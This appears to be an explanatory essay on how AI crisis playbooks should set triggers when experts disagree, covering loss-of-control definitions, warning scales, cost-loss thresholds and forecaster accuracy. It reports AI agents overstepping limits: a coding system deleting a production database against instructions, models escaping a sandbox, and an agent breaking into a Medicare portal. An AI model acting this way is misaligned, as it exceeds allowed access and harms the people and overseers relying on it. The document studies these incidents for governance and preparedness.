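# Whose Judgment Should AI Crisis Playbooks Use When Experts Disagree?

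## What an AI crisis playbook is and where experts disagree

An AI crisis playbook is a plan that sets out in advance what should trigger a response to an emergency involving advanced AI, what actions to take and who makes the decisions. The emergency could be a criminal group using a model to attack hospital networks, a model helping someone make a biological weapon, or a loss of control, where an AI system acts outside human control and people can regain control only at great cost or not at all. Governments have long written plans for floods, epidemics and cyberattacks, and their writers can consult records of past disasters. There are almost no such records for AI emergencies, so the writers of an AI playbook have to ask experts, whose estimates on the most serious questions differ by a factor of hundreds or more.

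### The parts of a playbook

A full playbook defines the event, lists warning signs, specifies triggers and actions, and names the people who decide. All of this reads like administrative text, but every part reflects somebody's opinion.

Experts disagree about what counts as loss of control. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI describes it as people losing the ability "to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". The International AI Safety Report, a review by a large international group of experts, reserves the term for AI systems that operate outside anyone's control with "no clear path to regaining control". *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) applies both definitions to a real case in which an AI coding system deleted an entire production database after being explicitly told to change nothing. The incident counts as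 a loss of control under the EU definition but not under the Safety Report's, because people regained control easily. Both definitions came out of long consultations with many experts, so a planner cannot settle the disagreement by finding a more careful group of experts.

Warning signs are things people can observe before an emergency that experts believe lead up to it. Choosing them requires causal judgments, such as that a model which lies in a laboratory test is a step nearer to escaping control outside the laboratory. Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025), in *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, found no clear consensus on which capabilities could lead to loss of control or which signs give the best warning. They add that a model may behave differently in tests than in use.

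A trigger is the observable event or estimated probability at which the playbook calls for a given action. Setting one requires estimating how likely the danger is once a warning sign appears, and deciding how many false alarms the country will accept in order to catch a real danger. Different people can make these two judgments. Somani's team found that AI companies' safety frameworks differ on how to escalate, and that no clear thresholds exist for when a loss-of-control incident should start an emergency response.

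Emily Grundy and Greg Sadler of the Australian charity Good Ancestors give a typical list of actions in an article for The Strategist, reprinted by Open Forum as *Australia needs an AI crisis plan*. Officials might restrict access to the model, change its settings, pause the service or return it to an earlier version, isolate the affected systems, or work with the companies that supply the computing power. Engineers can estimate whether each step would stop the system. They are less able to judge what would break if a bank or hospital lost a service it depends on, so planners need to ask the bank and the hospital. Speed also matters. Somani and colleagues warn that containment may fail if an AI system gains control of significant resources before anyone detects the problem.

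Ministers and lawyers, more than scientists, settle who declares the emergency and who can order a company to switch something off, but the label that technical staff put on an event often determines which procedure applies. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, handled two incidents differently, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*. When its models escaped a sandbox (a closed test environment) and reached Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, OpenAI followed a traditional playbook for security incidents. When its agents wrote roughly 18,000 posts to a dormant German-language wiki, it treated the episode as misalignment, meaning AI acting in ways its users did not intend. Reuters reported that the company's leaders had known about the wiki for weeks and kept it hidden.

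### Plans and warning scales in 2025 and 2026

The documents now available to planners mostly fill in one or two of these parts. The report by Somani's seven-person team, which the research organisation RAND published in July 2025, is closer to a list of what is missing. The team wants governments and developers to agree on a definition and on criteria for detection. It asks developers to write and rehearse escalation protocols, and governments to consider mandatory reporting. The team presents all this as its own findings.

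Stix's team, at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, went furthest on the definition. In their November 2025 playbook they read 130 works by academics, think tanks and government agencies and found 40 scenarios that counted as loss of control under at least one of four definitions. They kept the 12 that were concrete enough for a rough estimate of economic cost. About half of the estimates came from published work on the same or a similar disaster, and the authors did back-of-the-envelope sums for the rest. From this they drew three grades:

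- **Deviation** causes some harm or inconvenience and stays below about $1.4 billion in losses, a line the authors took from a 2011 US homeland-security assessment and adjusted for inflation.
- **Bounded loss of control** does great damage and is difficult, though possible, to contain.
- **Strict loss of control** is permanent and as severe as an event can be, such as human extinction.

The grades give officials a vocabulary they lacked, but how they were made matters to anyone who wants to use them as triggers. The paper plots severity against persistence, meaning how hard the harm is to interrupt, but uses the same dollar figure for both, so the plot contains only one measurement. Four of the 12 scenarios end in extinction, partly because, as the paper concedes, extinction is easy to price. The least costly scenario comes to $30 billion, so the lowest grade is empty, although a wiped database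 and most other events an official on duty would have to classify belong there. The scale reflects the judgment of four authors reading other people's scenarios, and they expressly decline to say how likely any scenario is. Most of their practical advice is about preventing harm by limiting where AI systems work, what they can reach and what they may do without asking.

In *AI Loss of Control Risk* (February 2026), Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly of the Institute for Security and Technology, a US think tank, adapt a method that intelligence agencies use to detect and track approaching threats. They chose seven warning signs, or indicators: scheming, manipulation, deception, self-preserving behaviour, unauthorised acquisition of resources, competent pursuit of the wrong goal in new situations, and drift in a model's behaviour over time. At Level 0 of their warning scale, nobody has seen any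 indicator. At Level 1 the indicators appear only in research settings or controlled evaluations, at Level 2 in isolated incidents in real use, and at Level 3 in several such incidents with a consistent pattern. Level 4 covers widespread incidents, measurable harm, or three or more indicators in a single case. At Level 5 control has failed and corrective measures do not work.

The three authors drew on a working group of technical and policy experts and thank 12 contributors, but take sole responsibility for the analysis. One author, Steven Kelly, had retired from the FBI and came to the institute from the staff of the US National Security Council, so a national-security official helped create the scale.

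China is the only country with a national-level plan for an AI crisis, according to Grundy and Sadler in The Strategist. Its National Emergency Response Plan of February 2025 lists AI security among possible national disasters, alongside earthquakes and cyberattacks. National guidelines set severity levels for AI incidents and a four-phase response. Grundy and Sadler do not describe whose estimates were used to set the severity levels.

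Grundy and Sadler wanted Australia to follow. Australia's crisis framework gives each type of hazard a lead minister and a national plan. The September 2024 version covers 14 hazards, according to ANAO, the national audit office. AI incidents do not fit neatly into any of them. The closest is a cyber incident, for which the Department of Home Affairs' *Australian Cyber Response Plan* makes the Minister for Cyber Security the lead. Grundy and Sadler worried that officials would use the cyber plan by default and involve the wrong people. Sadler had worked on disaster planning, and the pair based their argument on how such frameworks operate. They had no Australian AI incident to point to at the time, though one has since occurred.

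### The Medicare portal incident

Early on 19 June 2026, Australian time, an OpenAI agent researching a question about medical spending hacked into the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, a public website with aggregate figures on health spending and drug subsidies. The internal agent lacked the usual safeguards of public models and had already tried and failed to get non-public data from another agency. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what happened next, using almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that a minister tabled in parliament. The agent read parts of the portal's program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created a small test file on the server. The government said the agent accessed no personal information, according to an Associated Press report in Broadband Breakfast, *OpenAI's Breach of Australian Health Department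 Website Prompts Rebuke From Prime Minister* (2026).

OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, after a review of billions of past agent runs. On 10 September the company emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, at an address meant for tip-offs from the public. Staff found the email about 36 hours later in a daily check of the inbox, and confirmed the flaw on 15 September. The Prime Minister's office, the AI Safety Institute and the National Cyber Security Coordinator learned of the breach nine days after the email was sent.

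About 92 days passed between the break-in and word of it reaching the Prime Minister's office. Up to 54 of them passed before OpenAI recorded the breach, and even a well-drafted reporting trigger would not have shortened that period, because someone has to notice a problem before a trigger can apply. Another 29 days passed between OpenAI's record and its email, and nine more inside the government. An unclear trigger therefore accounts for less than 38 days of the delay, since part of the last nine was spent checking that the flaw was real.

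Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told a parliamentary inquiry that the company had delayed because it wanted to understand more of the facts before speaking to anyone affected (Information Age, *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*, 2026). Kwon now thinks it is better to share partial information early. In effect, OpenAI had been using its own trigger, near-certainty, which nobody outside the company had agreed to. Kwon also accepted that Services Australia might never have discovered the breach without the email.

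A published scale would not have settled the matter by itself, because the level depends on who is grading and what they have been told. OpenAI's apology, *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), describes the episode as something that happened during internal training and evaluation, which suggests Level 1 on the scale that Tkeshelashvili and colleagues propose. But the server was a live government system, which suggests Level 2. OpenAI has since told more than 100 organisations about incidents with misaligned agents, which starts to look like the consistent pattern of Level 3. Services Australia could see one odd break-in, and only OpenAI could see the rest.

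The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet (PM&C) examined the government's role in its *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident*. It concluded that incident processes suited malicious cyber activity well but were not designed to identify and handle a novel case like this one. Nobody was sure how novel it was, so agencies did not consider the wider policy questions early. Grundy and Sadler had predicted a similar problem, but for a different reason. They had argued that AI incidents fall outside the official definition of a cyber incident, which covers harm to the confidentiality, integrity or availability of systems or data. The Medicare breach fell within that definition. It first looked like a software flaw, so cybersecurity staff handled it as one.

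The government accepted all 18 of the review's recommendations. It plans a regulator with power to penalise companies that fail to notify it "rapidly" of cybersecurity incidents, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). OpenAI and Anthropic have both said they would welcome mandatory reporting. "Rapidly" still needs a specific deadline, though, and the reviewers asked the government to consider reporting rules with a time limit.

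### Likelihood, remedies and values

Experts who disagree over a playbook may disagree about several things at once. The likelihood of catastrophe gets the most attention, and estimates of it vary enormously. Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in physics for work on neural networks, has put the chance that AI drives humanity extinct within three decades at 10% to 20%. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton, has put the risk below 0.01%. Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). Depending on the question, between 38% and 51% gave at least a 10% chance of outcomes as bad as human extinction. AI specialists also tend to give higher figures than superforecasters, generalists with a proven record of accurate short-term forecasts.

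Some of the apparent spread in estimates comes from how people define loss of control. Two people could agree on every fact about AI systems and still give different answers. One, using the EU's definition, could reasonably hold that loss of control has already happened, while the other, using the Safety Report's definition, could put its probability at 1% for the coming year.

Experts who agree on the odds can still disagree about what would work. Stix and colleagues think current understanding of what AI systems can do and are inclined to do is too limited to base governance on, so they would rather control what a system can access. Tkeshelashvili's team bases its whole scale on inclinations such as scheming, deception and self-preservation. A planner who follows Stix's approach audits permissions, while one who follows Tkeshelashvili's collects reports of bad behaviour. Evidence could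 in principle narrow this disagreement. It would support Tkeshelashvili's approach if incidents tend to follow the warning behaviours, and Stix's if they tend to follow loose permissions, whatever the model's record.

Such evidence would not settle a dispute about what matters. Tkeshelashvili's team writes that a 5% probability of the worst case should be enough to make loss of control a national priority, but they do not say that the probability is 5%. Their threshold is a judgment about how much risk a country should tolerate, and someone could accept every forecast in their report and still set it at 1% or 20%. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese made both a factual judgment and a value judgment at one press conference when he called the direct implications of the Medicare breach minor and the incident "completely unacceptable". A security engineer could correct him about the implications,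 but has no more authority than any other voter on whether the incident was acceptable.

### Scoring a probability forecast

When experts disagree about likelihood, their forecasts can be scored against what happens, but only if they give numbers. Stix's team, for example, argues that it is "highly unlikely" that society would never encounter a loss-of-control threat. One reader may take that to mean a 10% chance and another 0.1%.

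A probability forecast gives the chance that a checkable event will happen by a certain date. For example, a forecaster might give an 80% chance that an AI company will report an agent breaking into an outside system before the end of March. If no company reports this, the forecaster was not necessarily wrong, because the forecast allowed a 20% chance of that outcome. Judging a forecaster therefore requires many forecasts. Calibration is how closely the stated probabilities match how often the events happen. If a forecaster is well calibrated, about 70% of the events they call 70% likely will happen. Overconfidence means giving probabilities closer to 0% or 100% than the forecaster's record justifies. An expert is overconfident if, for example, only 70% of the events they call 95% certain happen.

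The usual measure of forecast accuracy is the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome. The outcome counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. An 80% forecast scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if the event happens and (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 if it does not. A forecaster's score is the average over many questions, and lower is better. Always forecasting 50% scores 0.25 whatever happens, so 0.25 is a useful baseline for a forecaster with no information.

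Squaring the gap penalizes confident mistakes heavily and gives forecasters a reason to state the probability they believe. Suppose that events of some kind happen 80% of the time. A forecaster who says 80% will average a penalty of 0.8 × 0.04 + 0.2 × 0.64 = 0.16. One who says 95% to sound decisive will average about 0.18, and one who says 99% about 0.20. In general, stating a probability *q* when the true frequency is *p* adds (*q* − *p*)² to the average penalty, so shading the number in either direction makes the expected score worse.

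Good calibration alone does not make a forecaster useful. If an agency receives 100 alerts about AI systems in a year and 10 turn out to be real, an analyst who says "10%" to every alert is perfectly calibrated but gives the duty officer no help in deciding which to open first. That analyst's Brier score is 0.09, where lower is better. A second analyst gives 70% to ten of the alerts, of which seven are real, and about 3% to the other ninety, of which three are real. This analyst is just as well calibrated but scores 0.05. The improvement comes entirely from separating the likelier alerts from the rest, which is what a playbook's warning signs are supposed to do.

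Scoring works worst where experts are furthest apart. Suppose one expert puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 1% a year and another at 0.01%, and ten years pass without a catastrophe. The first expert thought there was about a 90% chance of that and the second about 99.9%, so the outcome is consistent with both forecasts. The Brier scores for their annual forecasts are 0.0001 and 0.00000001, both nearly perfect. To tell the experts apart in time to be useful, a planner has to score them on other questions that come up often and resolve soon, and then decide how far skill on those questions carries over to an event that has never happened.

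## Separating questions of fact from questions of value

Before scoring any forecaster, a planner has to identify the claims in the plan that events could prove right or wrong. A line in a playbook usually reads like one instruction, but it raises several questions that different people are qualified to answer.

### Sorting the questions

In *AI Emergency Preparedness* (2024), Wasil, Smith and colleagues urged the US government to write triggers, or "red lines", into plans for specific AI emergencies. In one of their scenarios, a company's safety teams fear that a new model will soon hack its way out of its research environment and copy itself to a remote data centre.

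In an invented example, a developer reports that one of its agents has copied itself to outside servers. Under the playbook, a minister must then order an emergency suspension of the developer's service. The suspension would cost $2 billion and would prevent a $40 billion loss if the agent would otherwise do serious harm. This instruction involves at least four questions.

| Question | Kind | What could settle it |
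|---|---|---|
| Will the owner of the outside servers confirm the copy within three days? | Near-term fact | Somebody checks the servers |
| If nobody intervenes, how likely is the agent to do serious harm? | Fact without precedent | No record of similar cases exists |
| Would a suspension stop the copies, and which hospitals would lose a service they need? | Effect of an action | Drills, engineering tests and past outages give partial answers |
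| How many cancelled operations should a country accept to reduce the danger? | Value choice | No observation can settle it |

The question about confirming the copy and the question about the chance of serious harm are both matters of fact, but planners can score forecasters soon only on the first.

Everyday words often mix questions of fact with questions of value. Suppose an official asks two engineers whether the agent is dangerous. Both put the chance of disaster at 1%, but one says no because that seems low, and the other says yes because that seems high. The official hears a technical dispute, although the engineers agree on the facts.

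Surveys of experts rarely cover every question a planner needs answered. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts how severe 24 AI risks were, who was vulnerable to them and who was responsible for them. The researchers judged the disagreement over responsibility to be largely normative. They did not ask which countermeasures would work or what those would cost, so a planner considering a suspension needs another source for that information.

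### The threshold for acting

Weather forecasters worked out long ago how likely a danger must be before acting makes sense. Let *p* be the probability that the harm will happen if nobody acts, *L* the loss that acting would avert, and *C* the cost of acting. A government that suspends the service incurs *C* whether or not the danger is real, while one that waits faces an average loss of *pL*, because it loses *L* if the danger is real and nothing if it is not. Suspending therefore leads to a smaller average loss when *pL* is greater than *C*, which means when *p* is above the threshold *p\** = *C*/*L*.

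In the invented example, *p\** is $2 billion divided by $40 billion, or 5%. If the chance of harm is 3%, waiting costs $1.2 billion on average and the government should wait. If it is 10%, waiting costs $4 billion and the government should suspend. Since only the ratio matters, officials who cannot agree on a dollar figure for the harm or the suspension may still agree that the harm would be about 20 times as bad.

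A low threshold means many false alarms. Roulston and Smith (2004), in *The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited*, apply the rule to Aesop's fable. Six villagers who each lose an hour of work at $10 an hour lose a total of $60, while a wolf that takes three sheep at $200 each costs them $600. The boy should therefore shout if he thinks there is at least a 10% chance of a wolf, and up to 90% of his alarms could be false without any mistake on his part. With a 5% threshold, up to 19 in 20 suspensions could prove unnecessary. A minister who has not explained this beforehand will have trouble explaining it after two unnecessary suspensions.

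The threshold also shows which disagreements affect the decision. If one expert puts the chance of harm at 8% and another at 60%, both estimates are above the threshold and lead to a suspension. Estimates of 2% and 8% are much closer, but they lead to opposite decisions because only the second is above the threshold.

If the government decides that the harm should count for twice as much because its victims never agreed to run the risk, *L* becomes $80 billion and the threshold falls to 2.5%. If it instead gives double weight to the patients and businesses that a suspension would hurt, *C* becomes $4 billion and the threshold rises to 10%. With the chance of harm at 4%, the first change turns a decision to wait into a decision to suspend, even though nobody has learned anything new about the agent.

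The same calculation can reveal the values behind an existing rule. OpenAI held back news of the Medicare breach until it was nearly certain of the facts. A threshold close to 100% makes sense only if a premature warning would do almost as much harm as it could prevent, which is hard to believe when the warning is an email.

### When the assumptions fail

The rule assumes the action works. If the suspension had only a 50% chance of stopping the harm, it would avert $20 billion on average instead of $40 billion, and the threshold would double to 10%. This is a serious worry in the invented example, because the copies are on servers the developer does not control. The $40 billion figure is correct only if switching off the service would disable them, perhaps because they still rely on it to run.

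When a company ignores the order, its customers suffer no outage, so the country avoids *C* but still risks *L*. If a fixed share of companies disobey, these two effects cancel out and the threshold stays at *C*/*L*. If each false alarm makes companies less likely to obey, the country does better by giving fewer orders.

Roulston and Smith modelled the cry-wolf problem with a public whose compliance rate equals the warning threshold, so a 30% threshold gets 30% compliance. If forecasts of every probability are equally common, their formula raises the invented example's 5% threshold to about 58%. The UK Met Office was using 60% for its early warnings of severe weather at the time. But Roulston and Smith say the real link between false alarms and compliance is poorly understood. When they assumed that confident forecasts were rare and users very intolerant of false alarms, raising the threshold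 cut average costs by less than 5%. AI emergencies probably resemble that case, and a minister can fine a company that disobeys, so the cry-wolf problem is a weak reason to set the threshold much above *C*/*L*.

The rule also minimises average losses, but a country may care more about avoiding the worst ones. Stephenson (2025), in *The Economic Value of Forecasts in Reducing Extreme Total Losses*, compared the two aims for an imaginary hazard that strikes on one day in 30 and costs a tenth as much to guard against as to suffer. The warning system should raise a false alarm on about 8% of harmless days to minimise average losses, but on about 23% to limit losses in an unusually bad month. By the same reasoning, a government that mainly wants to avoid ruin would suspend the service at some probability below 5%. How far below depends on how much it is willing to pay for safety in an ordinary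 year.

Finally, *C* and *L* must be measured on the same scale. In *Decisions, decisions…!*, Palmer and Richardson (2014) give the example of a regional governor who may have to evacuate a coastal city before a hurricane. They acknowledge that the method must assume that losses, including human suffering, can in principle be given a numerical value.

The severity scale used by Saeri and colleagues shows how hard it is to separate fact from value. Its "catastrophic" level starts above one million deaths or $100 billion in financial losses, which implies that a death is worth about $100,000. They raised the financial threshold from $10 billion after a pilot test because some AI risks already cause more damage than that each year. The change was sensible, but it also multiplied the implied value of a life by ten. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that their levels may not be equivalent across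 types of harm. They ask how many deaths would equal the systematic suppression of voters, a question engineers are no better placed to answer than anyone else.

### Can experts leave the values to others?

Philosophers of science have argued since the 1950s about whether experts can supply *p* and leave *C* and *L* to others.

Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, argued that making value judgments is part of doing science. Evidence is never complete, so scientists have to decide when it is strong enough to accept or reject a hypothesis, and that depends on how bad a mistake would be. They should demand more evidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of a toxic ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles is sound. Rudner wondered how sure the Manhattan Project's scientists had wanted to be that the first atomic bomb test would not start an uncontrollable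 chain reaction, and whether they had consciously asked themselves. An engineer who tells a minister that an AI agent is "contained" has also decided that the evidence is strong enough, given the harm a mistake could cause.

Jeffrey (1956) replied in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses* that scientists should give the probabilities of hypotheses, rather than accept or reject them, and let other people act on those probabilities. A batch of polio vaccine may be safe enough for a vet to use on a monkey but not for a doctor to use on a child, so a scientist who declares it safe or unsafe will be wrong for one of them. Roulston and Smith make the same point about weather forecasts. Unlike a probability, a plain "storm" or "no storm" contains a hidden assumption about the user's costs and losses. On this view, an expert panel should never answer yes or no to "Should we suspend the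 service?"

Rudner had anticipated the reply, arguing that announcing a probability of 4% means accepting the hypothesis that it is 4%. Jeffrey answered that scientists need not accept that hypothesis either, but he admitted that the difficulties with his view might be fatal. I think the difficulty is manageable for a playbook, because experts can give a range and planners can check whether the threshold falls inside it.

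Douglas (2000), in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science*, shows that value judgments enter long before anyone states a probability. In 1978 toxicologists at Dow Chemical published a study of liver tumours in rats that had been fed dioxin, a toxic pollutant. Pathologists re-examined the same slides in 1980 for the US Environmental Protection Agency and in 1990 for the paper industry, and the three readings gave different numbers of tumours. The seven pathologists in the 1990 review settled their disagreements by majority vote. A pathologist who calls every borderline growth harmless risks underregulation and more disease, and one who calls them all cancers risks needless costs to industry. Hiding which rats had received dioxin could not fully solve this problem, because the higher doses had visibly damaged the livers.

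The choice of model mattered even more. Countries that assumed dioxin had a safe dose set acceptable levels about 100 times higher than countries that assumed it had none, such as the US.

An analyst reading server logs after a suspected escape is in much the same position as those pathologists, and must decide, for example, whether a half-finished file transfer counts as a copy. The minister will see a total and probably never hear about the doubtful cases. Douglas concludes that scientists have to weigh the consequences of getting such judgments wrong, and that pretending otherwise is more dangerous than admitting it. Many specialists now reject the ideal of value-free science, as Dressel notes, but philosophers still argue about whether anyone has answered Jeffrey.

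Even if Douglas is right, that does not mean analysts should use their private values. They can report the total with and without the borderline cases, and show what changes under a different model. Doing so would have exposed the judgments in the dioxin dispute, though it will miss some that are built into methods analysts take for granted.

### Shading an estimate to be safe

Some value judgments get into estimates because experts deliberately change the number. Suppose a specialist believes that the copied agent has a 3% chance of doing serious harm. She worries that officials will do nothing, so she says 6%. That is above the 5% threshold, so the minister suspends the service. On her real estimate, the country has paid $2 billion to avoid an expected loss of $1.2 billion.

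She doubled the probability out of caution, but the threshold already included caution. It is as low as 5% because the harm would cost 20 times as much as the suspension. Doubling the probability has the same effect as doubling *L* to $80 billion, so she has overruled the government on how much the harm matters, without anyone noticing. Officials who suspect her of doing this may start halving her estimates and her colleagues' too, and they would then ignore a colleague's honest 6% because they would treat it as 3%.

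Scoring will do little to discourage an expert from saying 6% when the true probability is 3%, because the exaggeration adds only 0.0009 to her average Brier score. A bias that small shows up only over many forecasts. *Verification of The Weather Channel Probability of Precipitation Forecasts* (Bickel and Kim, 2008) checked 14 months of the channel's forecasts for 42 places in the US and found that they tended to overstate the chance of rain, especially in the warm half of the year. Forecasters might do this because people mind getting soaked more than carrying an umbrella they don't need, though the record cannot prove the motive. An AI playbook will never have so many comparable cases, so planners have to ask experts directly whether they have added a safety margin, and then remove it.

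Experts also cite caution to defend predictions that turned out wrong. The psychologist Philip Tetlock scored political experts' predictions for years, and those who had done badly often told him they had made "the right mistake" because it was better to be safe than sorry. Collins reports in *Tetlock’s Expert Political Judgment* that Tetlock adjusted the scores to allow for this, but a gap with the better forecasters remained.

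In *Making sense of science in policy and politics*, Roger Pielke uses the term "stealth issue advocate" for an expert who presents advocacy as neutral science. He doesn't object to open advocacy, which he considers essential to democracy. The specialist's 6% is a problem because it contains a preference that others cannot see and so cannot dispute.

### Who should set the costs and losses

Setting *C* and *L* requires both factual estimates and value judgments. Hospital managers can estimate how many operations a suspension would cancel, and economists can estimate the lost trade, but somebody still has to decide how much a cancelled operation matters compared with a small chance of a disaster.

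The argument for leaving this to experts is that the public judges risk badly. *An Overview of the Risk-based Model of AI Governance* (2025) describes strong psychological biases in how people see risks, depending on how close the risk is, whether they chose it and how much control they have. Experts are also more likely to be consistent from one emergency to the next. But some of these "biases" look to me like moral reasons. Most people think it is worse to endanger someone who never agreed to it than to let a volunteer take the same risk, and almost nobody has agreed to be at risk from an escaped AI agent.

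Pielke offers a better argument against expert authority. He prefers experts who clarify the options, whom he calls honest brokers, and thinks committees do this better than individuals. According to *Devaluing Science*, Adler's (2007) review of Pielke's work, the decision-maker then narrows the options using their own "preferences and values". Pielke adds that experts should behave differently when a tornado is approaching than when a country is setting its abortion policy. People in the path of a tornado all want to survive, so they mostly need information. An AI emergency would be like the tornado if the chance of serious harm were 60% and a suspension had almost no downside. When the chance is 4% and a suspension takes hospitals offline, it is closer to the abortion debate.

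Elected officials have an obvious claim to decide such cases because voters can remove them. But voters see the cost of a suspension at once and never see the disaster it prevented, so a minister deciding on the day has a reason to exaggerate *C*. The people most exposed to the harm may also have little say. The experts surveyed by Saeri and colleagues judged AI users and the general public most vulnerable to AI risks, and developers and governments most responsible for dealing with those risks.

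A citizens' assembly, in which randomly chosen residents hear evidence and make recommendations, could give the public a say in how to weigh deaths against outages. Ireland held one on abortion before its 2018 referendum. An assembly is far too slow for an emergency, so it would have to meet in advance, and whoever picks the witnesses can influence the result.

The developer has the weakest claim to decide what risk is acceptable, since it loses money in any suspension and other people bear most of the harm. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) proposes that the acceptable failure rate for an AI system should come from public deliberation outside the company, and be recorded so that regulators can audit it and affected people can challenge it. But according to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), leading companies use capability thresholds, which are limits based on what a model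 can do, to decide which risks to accept, and often leave out the safety margins that regulatory documents call for. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one developer a score of 0% on whether it had asked the public or regulators what risk was acceptable.

I think elected ministers should set and publish *C* and *L* before any emergency. They should use experts' estimates of the physical and economic effects and an assembly's advice on harms that have no market price. The minister on duty would then need only an estimate of *p* and a check that the suspension would still work. The figures would need regular review. For example, if more hospitals came to depend on the service and the cost of suspending it rose to $6 billion, the threshold would rise from 5% to 15%.

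## AI specialists, skilled forecasters and AI systems: who has been accurate

Even with a published threshold, the minister on duty needs somebody to estimate *p*, the chance of serious harm if the government does nothing. AI specialists understand the technology. Superforecasters have better records on general questions about world events. AI systems now match the best human forecasters on many short-term questions, for a few dollars an answer. Researchers have scored all three, but mostly on questions that resolve sooner and more clearly than the minister's.

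### Where superforecasters come from

Harford (2026) recalls in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?* that in the 1980s Tetlock noticed eminent analysts disagreeing fundamentally about how the Cold War was going. With disagreement that deep, it was hard to say what made them experts. When Tetlock scored political predictions, the experts did badly. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), a survey of AI researchers, cites a long-term study in which experts predicted political outcomes less accurately than crude statistical extrapolations did, and treats it as a reason to question its own respondents' accuracy.

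Tetlock later helped lead the Good Judgment Project, which recruited volunteers for forecasting tournaments funded by the US government. The project called its most accurate volunteers superforecasters. A smaller number have since qualified through Good Judgment Open, a public forecasting site. The superforecasters' advantage lasted over several years of geopolitical questions, according to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), so it was not just luck. A company, Good Judgment, now sells their forecasts.

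Ezra Karger, research director of the Forecasting Research Institute, where Tetlock is chief scientist, described the project's limits in *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris 2024). Ordinary people matched the experts in some fields and may have beaten them, but the tournaments did not measure how well people explained their forecasts. Karger thinks policymakers find it hard to rely on a bare number from strangers recruited online when their own analysts can give them reasons. The tournaments also mostly asked about familiar kinds of near-term events, such as elections and wars.

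### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

From June to October 2022, the institute asked 89 superforecasters and 80 specialists in fields such as AI, nuclear weapons, climate and biology to work on the same 172 questions about threats to humanity. The questions ranged from AI test scores due within two years to the chance of human extinction by 2100. Participants worked in teams, wrote out their reasons and argued online. They could earn bonuses for persuading others and for predicting others' forecasts.

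In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, the median specialist gave a 20% chance that by 2100 a catastrophe would kill at least a tenth of humanity within a few years, and a 6% chance of extinction by then. The median superforecaster gave 9% and 1%. These figures cover every cause, although people often quote the 6% and 1% as estimates for AI, as Karger did in the 2024 interview. For extinction caused by AI, the medians were about 3% for specialists and 0.38% for superforecasters. The two groups were furthest apart on AI and closest on nuclear war. People who gave a high estimate for one threat also tended to give high estimates for the others, which suggests that part of the disagreement is about how fragile the world is.

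Hardly any participants changed their forecasts. The peer-reviewed account, *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), argues that this would be puzzling if they had weighed evidence neutrally, because trading their best arguments for four months should have brought them closer together. It is less puzzling if people look for evidence that confirms what they already think, and do so more freely when no one will be able to check their forecasts for decades. The participants most worried about AI fitted this explanation, in that their forecasts were extreme only in the long range and they overestimated how worried others were about the long run.

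The format may also explain some of it. In the discussion under the institute's announcement, one participant recalled spending about 90 minutes on a single pandemic forecast, then often waiting more than a week for a reply and forgetting the details in the meantime. The dozen teammates appeared under usernames, most of them anonymous. About 51% of the specialists dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters.

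According to the same discussion, people in a companion survey of the public who gave their answers as odds ("1 in so many") put the risk of extinction about a million times lower than people who gave percentages. An institute employee expected the effect to be weaker among the tournament's participants, who were more used to the subject or to probabilities, but the institute had not tested this. Planners who ask experts about very small probabilities can easily check for the effect by requesting each estimate in both forms and querying any expert whose two answers disagree.

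### How the short-run forecasts turned out

By 2025 the answers to 38 of the questions were known. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities each group had assigned to the AI outcomes that occurred.

| What happened | Specialists | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
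| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Both groups expected much slower progress than occurred. If their predictions are treated as yes-or-no forecasts, the specialists' Brier score is about 0.58 and the superforecasters' about 0.82, both far worse than the 0.25 baseline.

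The specialists' smaller error on AI may reflect expertise, or it may reflect a general expectation that technology moves fast. They were also more optimistic than the superforecasters about green technology, but were less accurate there. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the specialists' was $3.50. And because AI beat expectations on all four tests, the four results are closer to one successful prediction than to four independent ones.

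Across all 38 questions, the gap between the most and least accurate groups was 0.18 standard deviations, too small to distinguish from chance. A sample of educated members of the public did far worse than either. Individual specialists and superforecasters did not beat two simple rules, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. The rules did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events that did not happen, or about quantities that change slowly.

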